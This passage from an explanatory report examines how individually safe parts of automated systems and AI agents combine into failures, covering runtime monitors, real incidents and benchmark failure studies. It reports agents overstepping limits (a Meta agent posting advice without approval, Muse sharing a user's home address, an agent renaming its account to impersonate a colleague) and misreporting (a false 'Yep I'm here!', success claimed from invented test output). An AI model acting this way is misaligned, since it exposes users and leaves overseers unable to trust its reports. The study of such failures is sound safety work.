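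Sometimes a step would need information that a later step is supposed to find. In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) consider a company that first chooses whom to interview and then whom to hire. The definition of fairness they use requires equal chances for suitable people from different groups.

Suppose a company is hiring from two groups, each with 100 people who would do the job well. In the first group, 80 of them have a good CV, but in the second only 40 do, because fewer received advice on writing one. The company interviews everyone with a good CV and hires half of the suitable people it interviews from each group. It hires 40 people from the first group and 20 from the second, even though each stage treats the people who meet its own standard equally.

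Bower and colleagues prove that fairness carries through both stages if people who are suitable for the job, rather than people with good CVs, have the same chance of an interview whichever group they belong to. A suitable person's chance of being hired is then the product of two chances that are equal across the groups. But whoever chooses candidates for interview would have to recognise who is suitable, and the company holds interviews partly to find that out.

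In the promotion case, a manager would need even more information to treat Alice and Frank alike: which other teams the company might have hired, how likely each was, and what would have happened in each. If the company hired Alice's team, Frank may never have worked there. The staff records don't contain information about these other possible teams, although the designer of the hiring procedure could work some of it out.

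In each of these cases, the improved specification depends on something outside the step itself: where a text came from, what a later stage requires or how an earlier stage forms teams. It can therefore become wrong when another part changes. Tests supported the belief that the Moerdijk catalyst was harmless, but those results no longer applied once the catalyst changed.

Experts also find it difficult to determine the right specification in advance. Leveson describes a fertiliser plant where a qualified team reviewed the carbon dioxide removal system before it went into operation. The team recommended 436 actions but missed the need to shut off a gas supply when another unit stopped. That omission contributed to a hydrogen fire.

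Better specifications are part of the remedy, as the sceptic says, and a stricter definition of "positive" would help in the hotel example. But to write such specifications, somebody has to study how the steps work together, and a step can follow them only if it receives the relevant facts.

### When safe parts do combine safely

Some combinations of monitors are safe by construction. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) considers monitors that watch an agent while it runs. Each monitor is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads events. The kinds of event it can read form its observation alphabet. If no two monitors' alphabets overlap, and each monitor enforces its own rule, all the rules hold when the monitors run together.

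Suppose one monitor reads only email events and allows at most 50 messages an hour, while another reads only file deletions and confines them to a temporary folder. Neither monitor changes what the other reads, so they cannot interfere with each other. Ng and colleagues base their proposition on standard results about such machines, and the computation needed to verify a combination like this grows only polynomially with its size.

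The guarantee covers only the rules that the monitors already enforce. Suppose a third monitor reads only database events and allows the agent to open customer records during office hours. The agent can open a record at noon and email it to a stranger a minute later without breaking any of the three monitors' rules. A rule against emailing customer records to outsiders concerns both database and email events, so no monitor that reads only one kind can enforce it.

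Checking a rule like that requires one monitor that reads both kinds of event, or several that share information. When monitors share events, Ng and colleagues use assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part has a guarantee that holds as long as its assumptions about the other parts are true. An engineer then checks that the other parts' guarantees, or known facts about the environment, justify every assumption.

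In the company with two agents, the database agent could guarantee that it labels all text from customer records. The email agent could guarantee that it never sends labelled text outside the company, assuming the labels are complete. Together, the two guarantees rule out the leak. If the database agent later starts producing unlabelled summaries, the engineer can see which assumption has failed. The method also exposes missing guarantees. The hotel's drafting step, for example, relies on a guest with a positive label being happy, but no earlier step guarantees that.

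Ng and colleagues report that assume-guarantee verification can take exponential time in the general case, although they consider it manageable for monitors with few states. Someone also has to state the property that the system should preserve. According to Spera, assume-guarantee methods usually check a fixed system against a property chosen in advance, whereas the closure method maps what a growing set of capabilities could reach.

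Designers can also build fair systems that stay fair when combined. For the advertising slot, Dwork and Ilvento suggest choosing one advertiser at random first and then running only that advertiser's classifier. If each advertiser is equally likely to be chosen, both visitors see the job advertisement 25% of the time. However, the slot stays empty more often, 35% of the time instead of 10% for the visitor who has just moved house.

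For hiring and promotion, Dwork and colleagues design the first stage so that similar applicants have similar chances of joining each relevant kind of team. The designers need to know only how strongly the promotion rule may respond to a team's make-up, not the exact rule. If the rule ignores the rest of the team, ordinary fair hiring is enough. Otherwise, the designers of the two stages have to agree on limits, much as the two agents need to agree on labels.

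### Possibility and frequency

The proofs show that safe or fair parts can form an unsafe or unfair whole, but not how often this happens. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that safe parts always make a safe whole, even if nearly every real combination is harmless.

Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks contained a step that required several capabilities together. Such steps are usually harmless. In one of Spera's examples, an agent can issue a travel itinerary only after it has booked both a flight and a hotel. The figure shows that agents often meet the kind of dependency the theorem requires, but Spera doesn't present it as a count of safety incidents.

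There is some evidence that the fairness problem occurs in practice. Dwork and Ilvento cite research by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker on advertising that was meant to be gender-neutral but reached people unevenly, because some groups' attention was in high demand. This shows the mechanism in a real market, but not how often it occurs in other systems.

The accidents Leveson describes show that working parts can combine to cause harm in engineering, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens either. Investigators start with cases that ended badly and rarely hear of plants where the same combination of working parts did no harm.

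## Real accidents in automated publishing and sharing

Chains like the hotel company's have caused real harm, and a few of these accidents are documented well enough to trace step by step. The fullest record dates from 2008, long before anyone built agents on language models. Two companies blamed each other in public, and one published the times when its software had acted.

### United Airlines, September 2008

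United Airlines filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2002 and came out of it four years later (The Register, *Google News farce triggers Wall Street sell-off*, 2008). On 8 September 2008, a new headline appeared on Bloomberg's trading terminals, "United Airlines files for Ch. 11 to cut costs." (Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts.) Shares in United's parent company, UAL, fell from $12.30 to $3 within the hour.

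UAL told Bloomberg that the report was wrong, and the exchange halted trading. More than 15 million shares had changed hands within minutes, a Washington Post reporter said in PBS NewsHour's *United Airlines Tallies Damage From False Stock Report*. The shares closed at $10.92, down 11.2% on the day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco* (2008). Nasdaq refused to cancel the trades, so anyone who had sold at the bottom bore the loss.

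The headline came from a 2002 article in the Chicago Tribune. A copy was still on the website of the South Florida Sun-Sentinel, which the Tribune Company also owned. In *Update on United Airlines story*, Google product manager Cohen (2008) gives Google's account, with times to the second for its crawler, a program that follows links to find new pages.

| Step | What it received | What it did | Its own rule |
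|---|---|---|---|
| "Popular Stories" box on the Sun-Sentinel's site | Counts of page views | Added a link to the old article between 10:17 and 10:36 on Saturday night, Pacific time | List what visitors are reading: met |
| Article page | The 2002 text, without a dateline | Displayed the text under the date 7 September 2008 | Show the current date at the top: met |
| Google's crawler | A new link to a page with one date on it | Indexed the article as new, so that it turned up in Google News searches | Date a story from its page: met |
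| Reporter at an investment newsletter | A search result for "bankruptcy 2008" with a current date | Posted a one-line brief to Bloomberg on Monday | Pass on fresh news of troubled companies: broken |
| Bloomberg's terminals | A headline from a regular contributor | Displayed it to traders worldwide | Carry contributors' headlines: met |

Neither company published its software's rules, so the last column gives the simplest rule that fits what happened.

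On this reading, the only step that broke its rule was the one carried out by a person, the reporter, who had reasons to trust the page. Richard Lehmann, the newsletter's publisher, told the Los Angeles Times that the story had a current date and appeared on a page with an item about Hurricane Ike, which was then in the news. The story never reached Google News's headlines pages, but the reporter still found it through a routine search for bankruptcies.

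None of the later steps received the year of the article. The Sun-Sentinel presumably had it on file, so a rule there could have kept old stories out of the box or printed the original date beside them. According to Cohen, the crawler could not find the year on the page. The reporter could have found out by calling United or looking for a court filing. Bloomberg had even less to check, because the article was by then a single line.

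A person was involved between the Sun-Sentinel and Bloomberg. The newsletter's reporter found the item and posted it, but lacked the same fact as the software. The Los Angeles Times editorial *United it fell* still argued the following week that none of this would have happened if a human being had been involved somewhere between the two. It also rejected stamping a date on every archived story and hoped that readers would become more sceptical instead, although a sceptical reader would have looked for a date.

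### Tribune's account and Google's

Tribune at first suggested a different order of events, in which Google picked the article out of the Sun-Sentinel's archive and the resulting visits pushed it into the list of most-viewed stories. Google replied that its crawler had opened the article only because the link was already in that list.

The times Cohen gives support Google's account. The crawler fetched the Sun-Sentinel's business page at 10:17:35 and found no link to the article. It fetched the page again at 10:36:38, found the link, and opened the article 19 seconds later. The first reader from Google News arrived at 10:39:57. According to Cohen, Tribune confirmed in a press release that this first visit came after the link had appeared.

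Tribune later said that traffic to the archive had pushed the six-year-old story into the list of popular stories. The editorial in the Los Angeles Times, which Tribune also owned, put that traffic at a single page view. This is at least plausible, because it was about half past one on a Sunday morning in Florida and few people were probably reading the business section.

Who made the mistake depends on what each part of the chain was meant to do, not just on the order of events. If the box was meant to show what visitors were reading, the old article belonged in it. If it was meant to guide them to the day's business news, it had failed before Google was involved. Google's crawler worked correctly if its job was to record the date on a page, but failed if its job was to tell readers when the story was written. Cohen remarks that the article lacked a standard newspaper dateline, which assumes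 that a newspaper ought to supply one. The Sun-Sentinel designed its pages for people, and nothing suggests it had made Google any promises about them.

In assume-guarantee terms, the crawler assumed that the only date on a page was the article's date, and no earlier step guaranteed this. The accident is a composition failure under the rules in the table, but a compounding error under the stricter rules that each company wanted the other to follow. The hotel company could settle which rules apply in an afternoon because it owns all five of its steps, whereas these steps belonged to four organisations, none of which could rewrite another's specification.

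### Instagram, September 2017

Olivia Solon, a journalist at The Guardian, posted a screenshot on Instagram of an email in which the sender threatened to rape and kill her. Her caption said that such messages were all too common for women on the internet. Nearly a year later, Facebook, which owned Instagram, showed the screenshot to her sister with an invitation to see Solon's photo and posts from other friends on Instagram.

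The Guardian's *Instagram uses 'I will rape you' post as Facebook ad* (2017) reports that a company spokesperson apologised and said the item was not a paid promotion but part of an effort to encourage engagement. According to the company, such items showed friends' content to people who weren't on Instagram or hadn't visited lately, and usually reached a small percentage of a person's Facebook friends. The company did not answer questions about how widely it had shared this one.

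It also didn't explain how its system chose the post. The usual account, that software picked the screenshot because it was "engaging", is an inference. The post had three likes and more than a dozen comments, and The Guardian suggested only that an algorithm might have counted these responses in the post's favour. A system that picked friends' posts at random would also sometimes have produced an invitation like this one.

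If the inference is right, the case closely resembles the bereaved guest's. The comments expressed sympathy, but a count of them includes only the fact that people responded and omits the reason, much as the label "positive" reflects a guest's praise and omits the death. Solon was entitled to publish the screenshot, her friends responded kindly, the count was accurate, and the invitation correctly described the image as her photo. Without knowing the rule for the selection step, we cannot say whether that step met it.

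A filter that reads text inside images could have caught the threat. The Guardian points out that the technology existed, although it was unclear whether Instagram used it for this purpose. Where such a filter runs matters as much as how accurate it is. Blocking the screenshot when Solon first uploaded it would have silenced a woman reporting abuse. Blocking it between selection and promotion would have been useful, and a false alarm at that point would have meant one fewer invitation for Instagram.

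So an ordinary filter at the right hand-off would probably have prevented this accident, without a check that read the whole sequence. But that filter would not catch a photograph of someone who has since died, posted with a loving caption. In 2014, according to The Guardian, Facebook had to apologise for automated "Year in Review" clips that showed users dead relatives and other painful memories. Such images may contain nothing offensive, and the harm depends on what has since happened to the person pictured, or on who is looking.

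### An unapproved answer at Meta, March 2026

The next two cases, both from 2026, involve modern AI agents. In the first, an engineer at Meta asked an internal AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent did so, then posted an answer to the forum without approval. An employee followed its advice, and for nearly two hours unauthorised employees had access to systems containing sensitive company and user data.

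The Information and The Verge first reported the incident. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, which relays The Information's report, says Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its scale. A spokesperson said that nobody had misused user data and that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. According to The Verge's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*, the answer should have gone only to the employee who requested it.

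At least two steps were wrong. The agent published an answer it should have delivered privately, and its advice was incorrect, as NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* also reports. If the advice had been sound, the unapproved post would probably have been only a breach of procedure. Private delivery would have put the bad advice in front of one engineer first, who might have spotted the error or passed it on. The case is therefore mostly a compounding error, although the exposure also required an employee to act on the answer and a system to accept the change.

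Different checks would have required different information. A forum rule could have blocked posts from the agent's account unless the engineer had confirmed them, without assessing the advice. Judging the advice itself would have required someone who knew the systems. A last check could have compared who could open the data before and after the change, and held the change if that list grew unexpectedly. This check would not have required the agent's text or knowledge that an agent was involved.

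Whether the last suggestion would have worked depends on how the data was exposed, and accounts differ. ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off Script* describes the post itself as opening access to the data, letting engineers who came across the post view information far beyond their authorisation. If so, a check on the employee's change would not have prevented the exposure. The Decoder and The Verge report that an employee acted on the advice, and this version has better support. But Meta has not published a detailed account, as ComplexDiscovery notes.

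### Muse and the keyboard, September 2026

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that acts across a user's apps, on 8 September 2026. Later that month, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let it manage his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. Muse agreed a price with a buyer for a computer keyboard, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. Robb told Sataua that he knew nothing about it (*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, 2026).

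*Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives a timeline from a screenshot that Robb published. The buyer reached Robb's building at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9:27, Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't available. The buyer gave up at 9:38 and left a negative rating. Muse then sent the buyer an apology in Robb's name and offered to try again another day.

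These times come from a message that Muse wrote to Robb afterwards. A language model's description of its own actions can be wrong, and the logs that would confirm it are presumably with Meta or in Robb's account.

Whether Muse broke a rule is in dispute. David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, said that when the company investigated similar reports, it consistently found that Muse had followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse did not ask him about the sale until the buyer had arrived. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that it was impossible to tell from the screenshots whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on authorisation it already had. Sataua reports that Meta later contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong.

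Muse had a safeguard for situations like this. All its dealings with the outside world pass through a separate system called Sentinel, which the agent cannot override, according to Sheasha's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026). Sentinel allows an action, blocks it or asks the user. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives worried that users who had to approve every small action would start approving by reflex. They therefore designed Muse to ask about sensitive actions and go ahead with lower-risk ones that the user had already authorised.

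It is hard to say which side of that line an address falls on. Marketplace sellers routinely give buyers a pickup location, and Meta (2026) describes a separate auto-reply feature that can use the pickup location in a listing. Haggling over a keyboard and agreeing on a time are also harmless on their own. Together, these actions committed a man, without his knowledge, to meeting a stranger at his home at night. A system that weighs each action separately could approve all of them, though Meta's published description doesn't show whether Sentinel did so here.

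One step was wrong, because Muse's reply at 9:27 was false. If Muse had written that nobody was available, the buyer would have left sooner and in a better mood, but he would still have had the address and been standing outside the building. Correcting the reply would not have prevented the main harm, which is characteristic of a composition failure. But if Robb had told Muse to ask before arranging a meeting, then arranging it was also an error, and the case looks much more like the one on the forum.

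Only Robb knew whether he could keep the appointment, but a check on the sequence would not have needed that information to stop Muse in time. It would have found an agreed price, a planned meeting at a private address and no message from Robb about either, which is reason enough to ask him. The question had to come before Muse sent the address, because Muse could not take it back afterwards. Robb has since added a simple approval step by telling Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him.

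### A bot detector and a protest movement

A safeguard can itself be the harmful step, as the closed flare route was at Moerdijk. On 17 October 2026 Meta's automated protections took down the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, around the weekend of its No Kings Day event. Some users suspected political censorship.

*Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes a technical explanation from Meta's spokesman Andy Stone. He said that a tool built on Claude, Anthropic's language model, was reading profiles, posts and hashtags through the account. Its activity rose about fourfold in intense bursts, and Meta's network security systems classified this as bot traffic.

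Stone called the enforcement incorrect, but the detector was right in the narrow sense that a program was doing the reading. The mistake was the response to that finding. Knowing that traffic is automated helps in deciding whether to slow an account down, but it is a poor basis for taking a political movement offline on its most important weekend, because it leaves out who runs the account and what they are using the tool for. A checkpoint between detection and removal could have limited the account's reading speed and left its posts up while a person looked into it.

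### What case reports can establish

The well-documented United case is enough to prove that a date on a web page can make an old story look new, and that a person in the chain may not notice. It also points to a missing safeguard, a record of where the article's date came from. The other cases are harder to diagnose with certainty because less is publicly known about their intermediate steps, including Instagram's selection rule, Robb's instructions to Muse and the change that exposed Meta's data.

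Even for the United incident, published accounts disagree about when the headline reached Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times reported about 11 a.m. Pacific time, and The Register reported about 11 a.m. Eastern. The Register is probably right, because the Los Angeles Times also reported that the shares hit their low early in the day, and 11 a.m. in California is 2 p.m. in New York.

The many reports of the Meta forum incident rest on a few original sources. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* traces the story to The Information and The Verge, which relied on company communications and an incident report. Later articles mostly repeat their accounts, sometimes with changes. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), has an AI-generated summary. Its explanation mentions "Meta's OpenClaw", although Meta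 had only compared its agent to OpenClaw, an open-source program.

The AI Incident Database's entry on the Instagram case, *Offensive Instagram User Content Displayed as Facebook Ad*, rests on two reports, Solon's own tweet and the article in her newspaper. The company apologised for the incident, so having only these two sources doesn't make the story doubtful. But the number of entries in such databases partly reflects what journalists hear about.

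Solon wrote for a national newspaper, and Robb had an audience for his reviews. If Muse had sent a buyer to the home of someone without followers, the public might never have learned of it. The companies don't say how often such accidents happen. We know from Singleton's statement that Meta had received similar reports before, but not how many. Robb's case is compatible with a rate of one bad pickup in a thousand, which would be alarming for a consumer product, and with one in ten million, which would call for a different response.

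Hindsight causes a different problem, because anyone who knows how an accident ended can write a rule that would have prevented it. Google could have refused to index any story without a dateline, but this might also have excluded a great deal of real news. Bloomberg could have held every bankruptcy headline until the company or a court confirmed it, which would have protected UAL's shareholders on 8 September but delayed true reports on other days. Either rule would have caught this accident, but one accident isn't enough to estimate how often the rule would raise a false alarm.

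Robb's instruction to Muse may have the opposite weakness of being too narrow. It covers pickups, but not booking a plumber for an afternoon when nobody is home. To find out how well a check works, somebody has to run it on many ordinary and harmful cases, including harmful ones its designers had not read about when they wrote it.

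## What recorded agent failures show

Reports of accidents like the one with Muse are missing intermediate steps because only the companies hold the logs. Researchers who run agents on test tasks can publish the whole trajectory, so others can look for where a failure began.

### The agent that renamed itself

TheAgentCompany is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that simulates a software company. In one task, an agent running on Amazon's Nova Pro model had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. Wang and colleagues reconstruct the run from the published log.

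The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page in its second browser action, and seven actions later it had renamed its own account "Alex Turner", so the directory listed two people with that name. It then guessed addresses for the repository and a wiki and ran two web searches, none of which worked. Next it opened a private conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, greeted him as Alex and asked him for the repository's address. Each time the system then prompted it to continue, it replied that Alex Turner had not answered yet. It did this 81 times before the run ended after 22 minutes, with nothing copied and the account still renamed.

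A local check on permissions or tone would have passed both actions, because an administrator is allowed to rename accounts and the message was polite and well formed. The agent could have noticed its mistakes, because the duplicate name was in the directory and Mike Chen's name was in the conversation. A simple program could have compared the greeting with the recipient if it had access to both.

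Given the task, renaming the account was wrong, so this is a compounding error. But correcting a single step might not have made the run succeed. With two Alex Turners in the directory, even a message to "Alex Turner" could have gone to the agent itself.

Wang and colleagues suggest three controls: a rule, set before the run, that the agent may read the directory but not change it; a check on the recipient; and a limit on how many identical waiting turns the agent can take before it must ask for help. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have changed the account's name back.

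### From symptoms to origins

The Alex Turner run is an illustration. Wang and colleagues' main evidence, published in November 2026, comes from 95 other failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a task. They took the runs from two public collections whose makers had already labelled them differently.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), based on a close reading of 150 trajectories. It sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. A language model then applied these labels to more than 1,600 trajectories. The human annotators' agreement score was 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but Wang and colleagues point out that this score rests on only 15 trajectories.

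Such labels can leave out how an error passed from one agent to another, as one of MAST's published trajectories shows. HyperAgent, a team of programming agents, was repairing a slider in the plotting library Matplotlib. The testing agent ran a script that opened a window for somebody to operate by hand, so the only output was a message about fonts. The agent still reported that the problem was solved, and ended its report with "The above output is just an example". The planning agent replied that the solution had passed its test, then closed the task. MAST labels this run "disobey role specification" and "information withholding". These labels describe the agents' behaviour, but an engineer also needs to know that the planning agent accepted the testing agent's invented example as a test result.

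The other collection, Who&When, does identify where each run went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gathered 184 failed runs from 127 systems, and three experts named the responsible agent and the "decisive" step in each. The decisive step is the earliest mistake that, if replaced with a correct action, would have turned the failure into a success. The same test separated the cockroach post from the bereaved guest's, but here the experts judged the result from the logs. The work took them 84 hours, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

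Wang and colleagues looked instead for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. Their protocol has 38 fields covering where the fault began, how later steps reused it, when it became visible, what evidence contradicted it, how anyone responded and which controls could have caught it. A fresh instance of Anthropic's model Claude filled in the fields for each run. It had to read the whole trajectory first and cite a step or line for every field that named a step.

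These records have no human agreement score, but Wang and colleagues compared their results with the human labels for the 88 runs from Who&When. The two matched to within one step in 52 runs, including 40 exact matches. Claude placed the origin earlier than the human label in 37 runs and later in 11. It often chose an earlier step because a plan already contained the false assumption that the decisive step acted on.

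This comparison tests only the location of the error, not the judgements about evidence and controls, where models can miss things. In *MASIF* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro searched 1,828 trajectories for what the study calls implicit failures. Two people audited 45 of those trajectories and found 21 more failures. Only five of the 21 turned up in both audits, so people miss things too.

A human check would be practical. The three experts in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) each spent about 31 minutes on a long run and 14 on a short one. At that pace, one expert could read all 88 Who&When runs in about 29 hours, although filling in 38 fields would take longer.

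### Early errors and late symptoms

In the 88 Who&When runs, the median error occurred 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came a median of 67% of the run later. Many runs were short, so the error often came almost immediately. In a nine-step run, 18% is the second step. The protocol also favours early steps because it requires identifying the earliest fault.

A larger study with a different definition found much the same. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs in which coding agents worked through a command line, 1,184 of which failed. They marked the error that determined the outcome, even if it was not the first, and two later points: "lock-in", after which the agent never got back on course, and the first visible sign of trouble.

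In failed runs, which had a median length of 27 steps, the median position was step 7 for the error, about step 12 for lock-in and about step 16 for the first sign. These medians come from separate distributions, so they don't describe a typical run. The median gap between an error and lock-in, for example, was only one step.

In one run, an agent tried at step 2 to move into the folder that held a repository. The command failed without printing an error, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first sign of the mistake came at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository and got a message that there was none.

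Claude drafted the labels for this study too, but two people reviewed every failed run and settled each label. Their agreement scores were 0.83 for the cause of the error and at least 0.94 for its timing. Both reviewers worked from the same draft, which may have made them more likely to agree.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analyses a sample of 385 faults from 13,602 issues and pull requests (bug reports and proposed code changes) in 40 agent projects. Bug reports don't show how far into a run an error occurred, so the study can't confirm that errors start early, but it does help explain why symptoms appear late. In 47 cases the fault was in how the software handled failures. This category includes code that suppresses an error message and lets the agent continue from a false state. The sample probably underrepresents such faults, because someone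 has to notice a bug before reporting it.

Shah and colleagues also found that 28% of faults came from mismatched data formats, for example when a program expects a pair of values and receives nothing. A format check at the hand-off would catch many of these faults, but not a false statement in the correct format, such as HyperAgent's test report.

An early check could prevent most of the work that agents waste by building on an error, but it has to detect the error before any visible trouble appears.

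### Evidence that nobody used

An early check would often have had evidence of the error. In 68 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure appeared, and in 32 of those 68 the evidence was already there when the error entered. In 60 of the 68 runs (88%), an agent received the evidence but did not act on it. Agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these 60 runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier, for example, noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified.

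The 72% figure combines results from very different systems. Contradicting evidence was present in 90% of runs by Magentic-One, a fixed team of agents, and in 64% of runs by teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembles for each task. Magentic-One's runs are much longer, which gives contradicting evidence more chances to appear.

Because Wang and colleagues studied only failures, their figures don't show whether successful agents make better use of evidence. Zhao and colleagues compared both and found visible error signals in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Where signals appeared, agents responded to at least one in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones. Part of this gap may come from the method, which counts only responses before lock-in. Successful runs never reach lock-in, but a failed run may reach it one step after the error, leaving the agent little time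 to respond.

In 29 of the 95 runs (31%), an agent, tool or verifier flagged that something had gone wrong. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the false belief or other bad state, but none removed it fully.

That result is less bad than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues selected failed runs and traced the fault that caused each failure, so they would hardly ever have counted a fault that the agent had fully repaired. In most of the 11 runs where they placed the origin of the failure later than the human label did, the agents had repaired the labelled error and then failed because of another. Zhao and colleagues found that agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs.

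Magentic-One's coordinating agent often noticed that the team was going in circles and ordered a new plan. The new plan changed the next action but still relied on the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form. In 24% of the coding agents' failed runs, the agent mainly tried to repair the wrong problem after lock-in. These runs accounted for 39% of all steps wasted after lock-in.

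A check on whether a repair worked should not rely on the agent's own report. In 26% of the failed coding runs, the agent claimed success based on evidence it had made up, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after lock-in.

### Which controls could have reached the failures

For each run, Claude listed every control that could have observed the error and acted on it, then chose the most direct one.

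| Control | What it does | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Reads evidence the working agent did not use | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| Task contract | Fixes the goal, limits and permissions before the run | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Re-checking the environment | Compares a belief with the actual files, pages or data | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Stall rule | Stops or escalates a run that makes no progress | 38 (40%) | 14 |
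| Provenance | Records the source of each stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | Lets a person veto or escalate | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Runtime policy | Applies fixed rules to each action | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests | Run the result against set requirements | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Coordination protocol | Enforces rules for messages and shared work | 18 (19%) | 4 |
| Information-flow control | Restricts where labelled data may go | 4 (4%) | 1 |
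| Restoring a saved state | Returns the agent to an earlier point | 1 (1%) | 0 |

Claude listed nearly four controls per run on average, so one run can count towards several controls' shares. The judge ranked first largely because it gets credit for reading evidence the agents ignored, so its rank mostly reflects the earlier finding about unused evidence. Provenance was most often the direct remedy, mainly because agents invented something in 25 of the runs. Some passed a placeholder such as "path_to_local_copy" to a tool, which then reported success. A rule against storing any claim without a source would have stopped most of these inventions.

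Engineers use information-flow control mainly against leaks and malicious instructions. These question-answering and programming tasks involved few of either, so its low figure doesn't show that it is weak.

All these shares are judgements in hindsight. Nobody reran the agents with a judge or a task contract. Measuring what a control prevents requires an experiment that adds the control or plants an error. The table also excludes successful runs, so it has no data on false alarms.

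To test something closer to a working judge, Zhao and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginning of a run and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in. When the model knew only the task's name, it caught 18.2% of the locked-in cases. With the task's main requirements, it caught 28.8%, and for errors in which the agent had ignored a requirement, the rate rose from 3% to 22%. It therefore missed at least 71% of locked-in cases, far more than the judge's 74% reach might suggest. It rarely raised a false alarm early in a successful run (2% to 3%), but it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in.

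The error is hard to find even with the finished log. The best methods Zhang and colleagues tried identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Those tests mostly used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 collection of 2,518 runs in which the best of six leading models still found the first mistake less than a third of the time.

Restoring the state saved just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have made the same error again. In the other four, the error had spread to shared information that a local restore doesn't reach. A saved state also doesn't show when to restore it, which probably explains why restoring appears only once in the table.

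Even 35 is probably too high for agents that act in the world. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so there was almost nothing to undo beyond the agents' own state.

### Why these records contain few composition failures

At least 75 of the 95 runs began with a wrong decision, an invention or a misread result. These are compounding errors, as are most of the failures Zhao and colleagues describe. But the counts are weak evidence of how common composition failures are, because of how researchers built the collections.

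Who&When includes only runs that failed their task, usually by giving a wrong answer or none. By that standard, the hotel chain's reply to the bereaved guest would count as a success. Annotators also had to assume a mistake, since they had to name a responsible agent and a decisive step. Wang and colleagues' protocol likewise begins with a fault. Neither scheme has a category for runs in which every step was right.

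MAST's systems also belong to a single owner. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that these systems share a coordinator and a workspace. It describes failures with no counterpart in MAST, which arise when agents work for different parties and keep their information private. The four organisations in the United case were in much the same position.

One group of failures in Who&When looks like a composition failure. Wang and colleagues searched the text of all 184 runs and found that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs had crashed when the model supplier's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of them, the script running the experiment then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. If the filter blocked what it was designed to block, and the script was designed to print an answer whenever a run ended, both worked correctly. Human annotators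 blamed the coordinating agent for 4 of these 25 failures and other agents, mostly the one that browsed the web, for the other 21.

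## Experiments on how errors spread between steps

In recorded runs, one mistake is often followed by others, but this doesn't establish that the first led to the rest, because a hard task can cause all of them. Experimenters can test whether an error leads to others by planting it in some runs and leaving it out of otherwise identical ones.

### Models that continue their own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

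Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69, so its accuracy per turn was falling as the task went on.

A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. If the model has written 41 instead of 40 and the next word is worth 5, then 46 is correct. An early mistake therefore doesn't automatically make later turns count as wrong, so the falling accuracy means the models were getting worse at looking up and adding the numbers.

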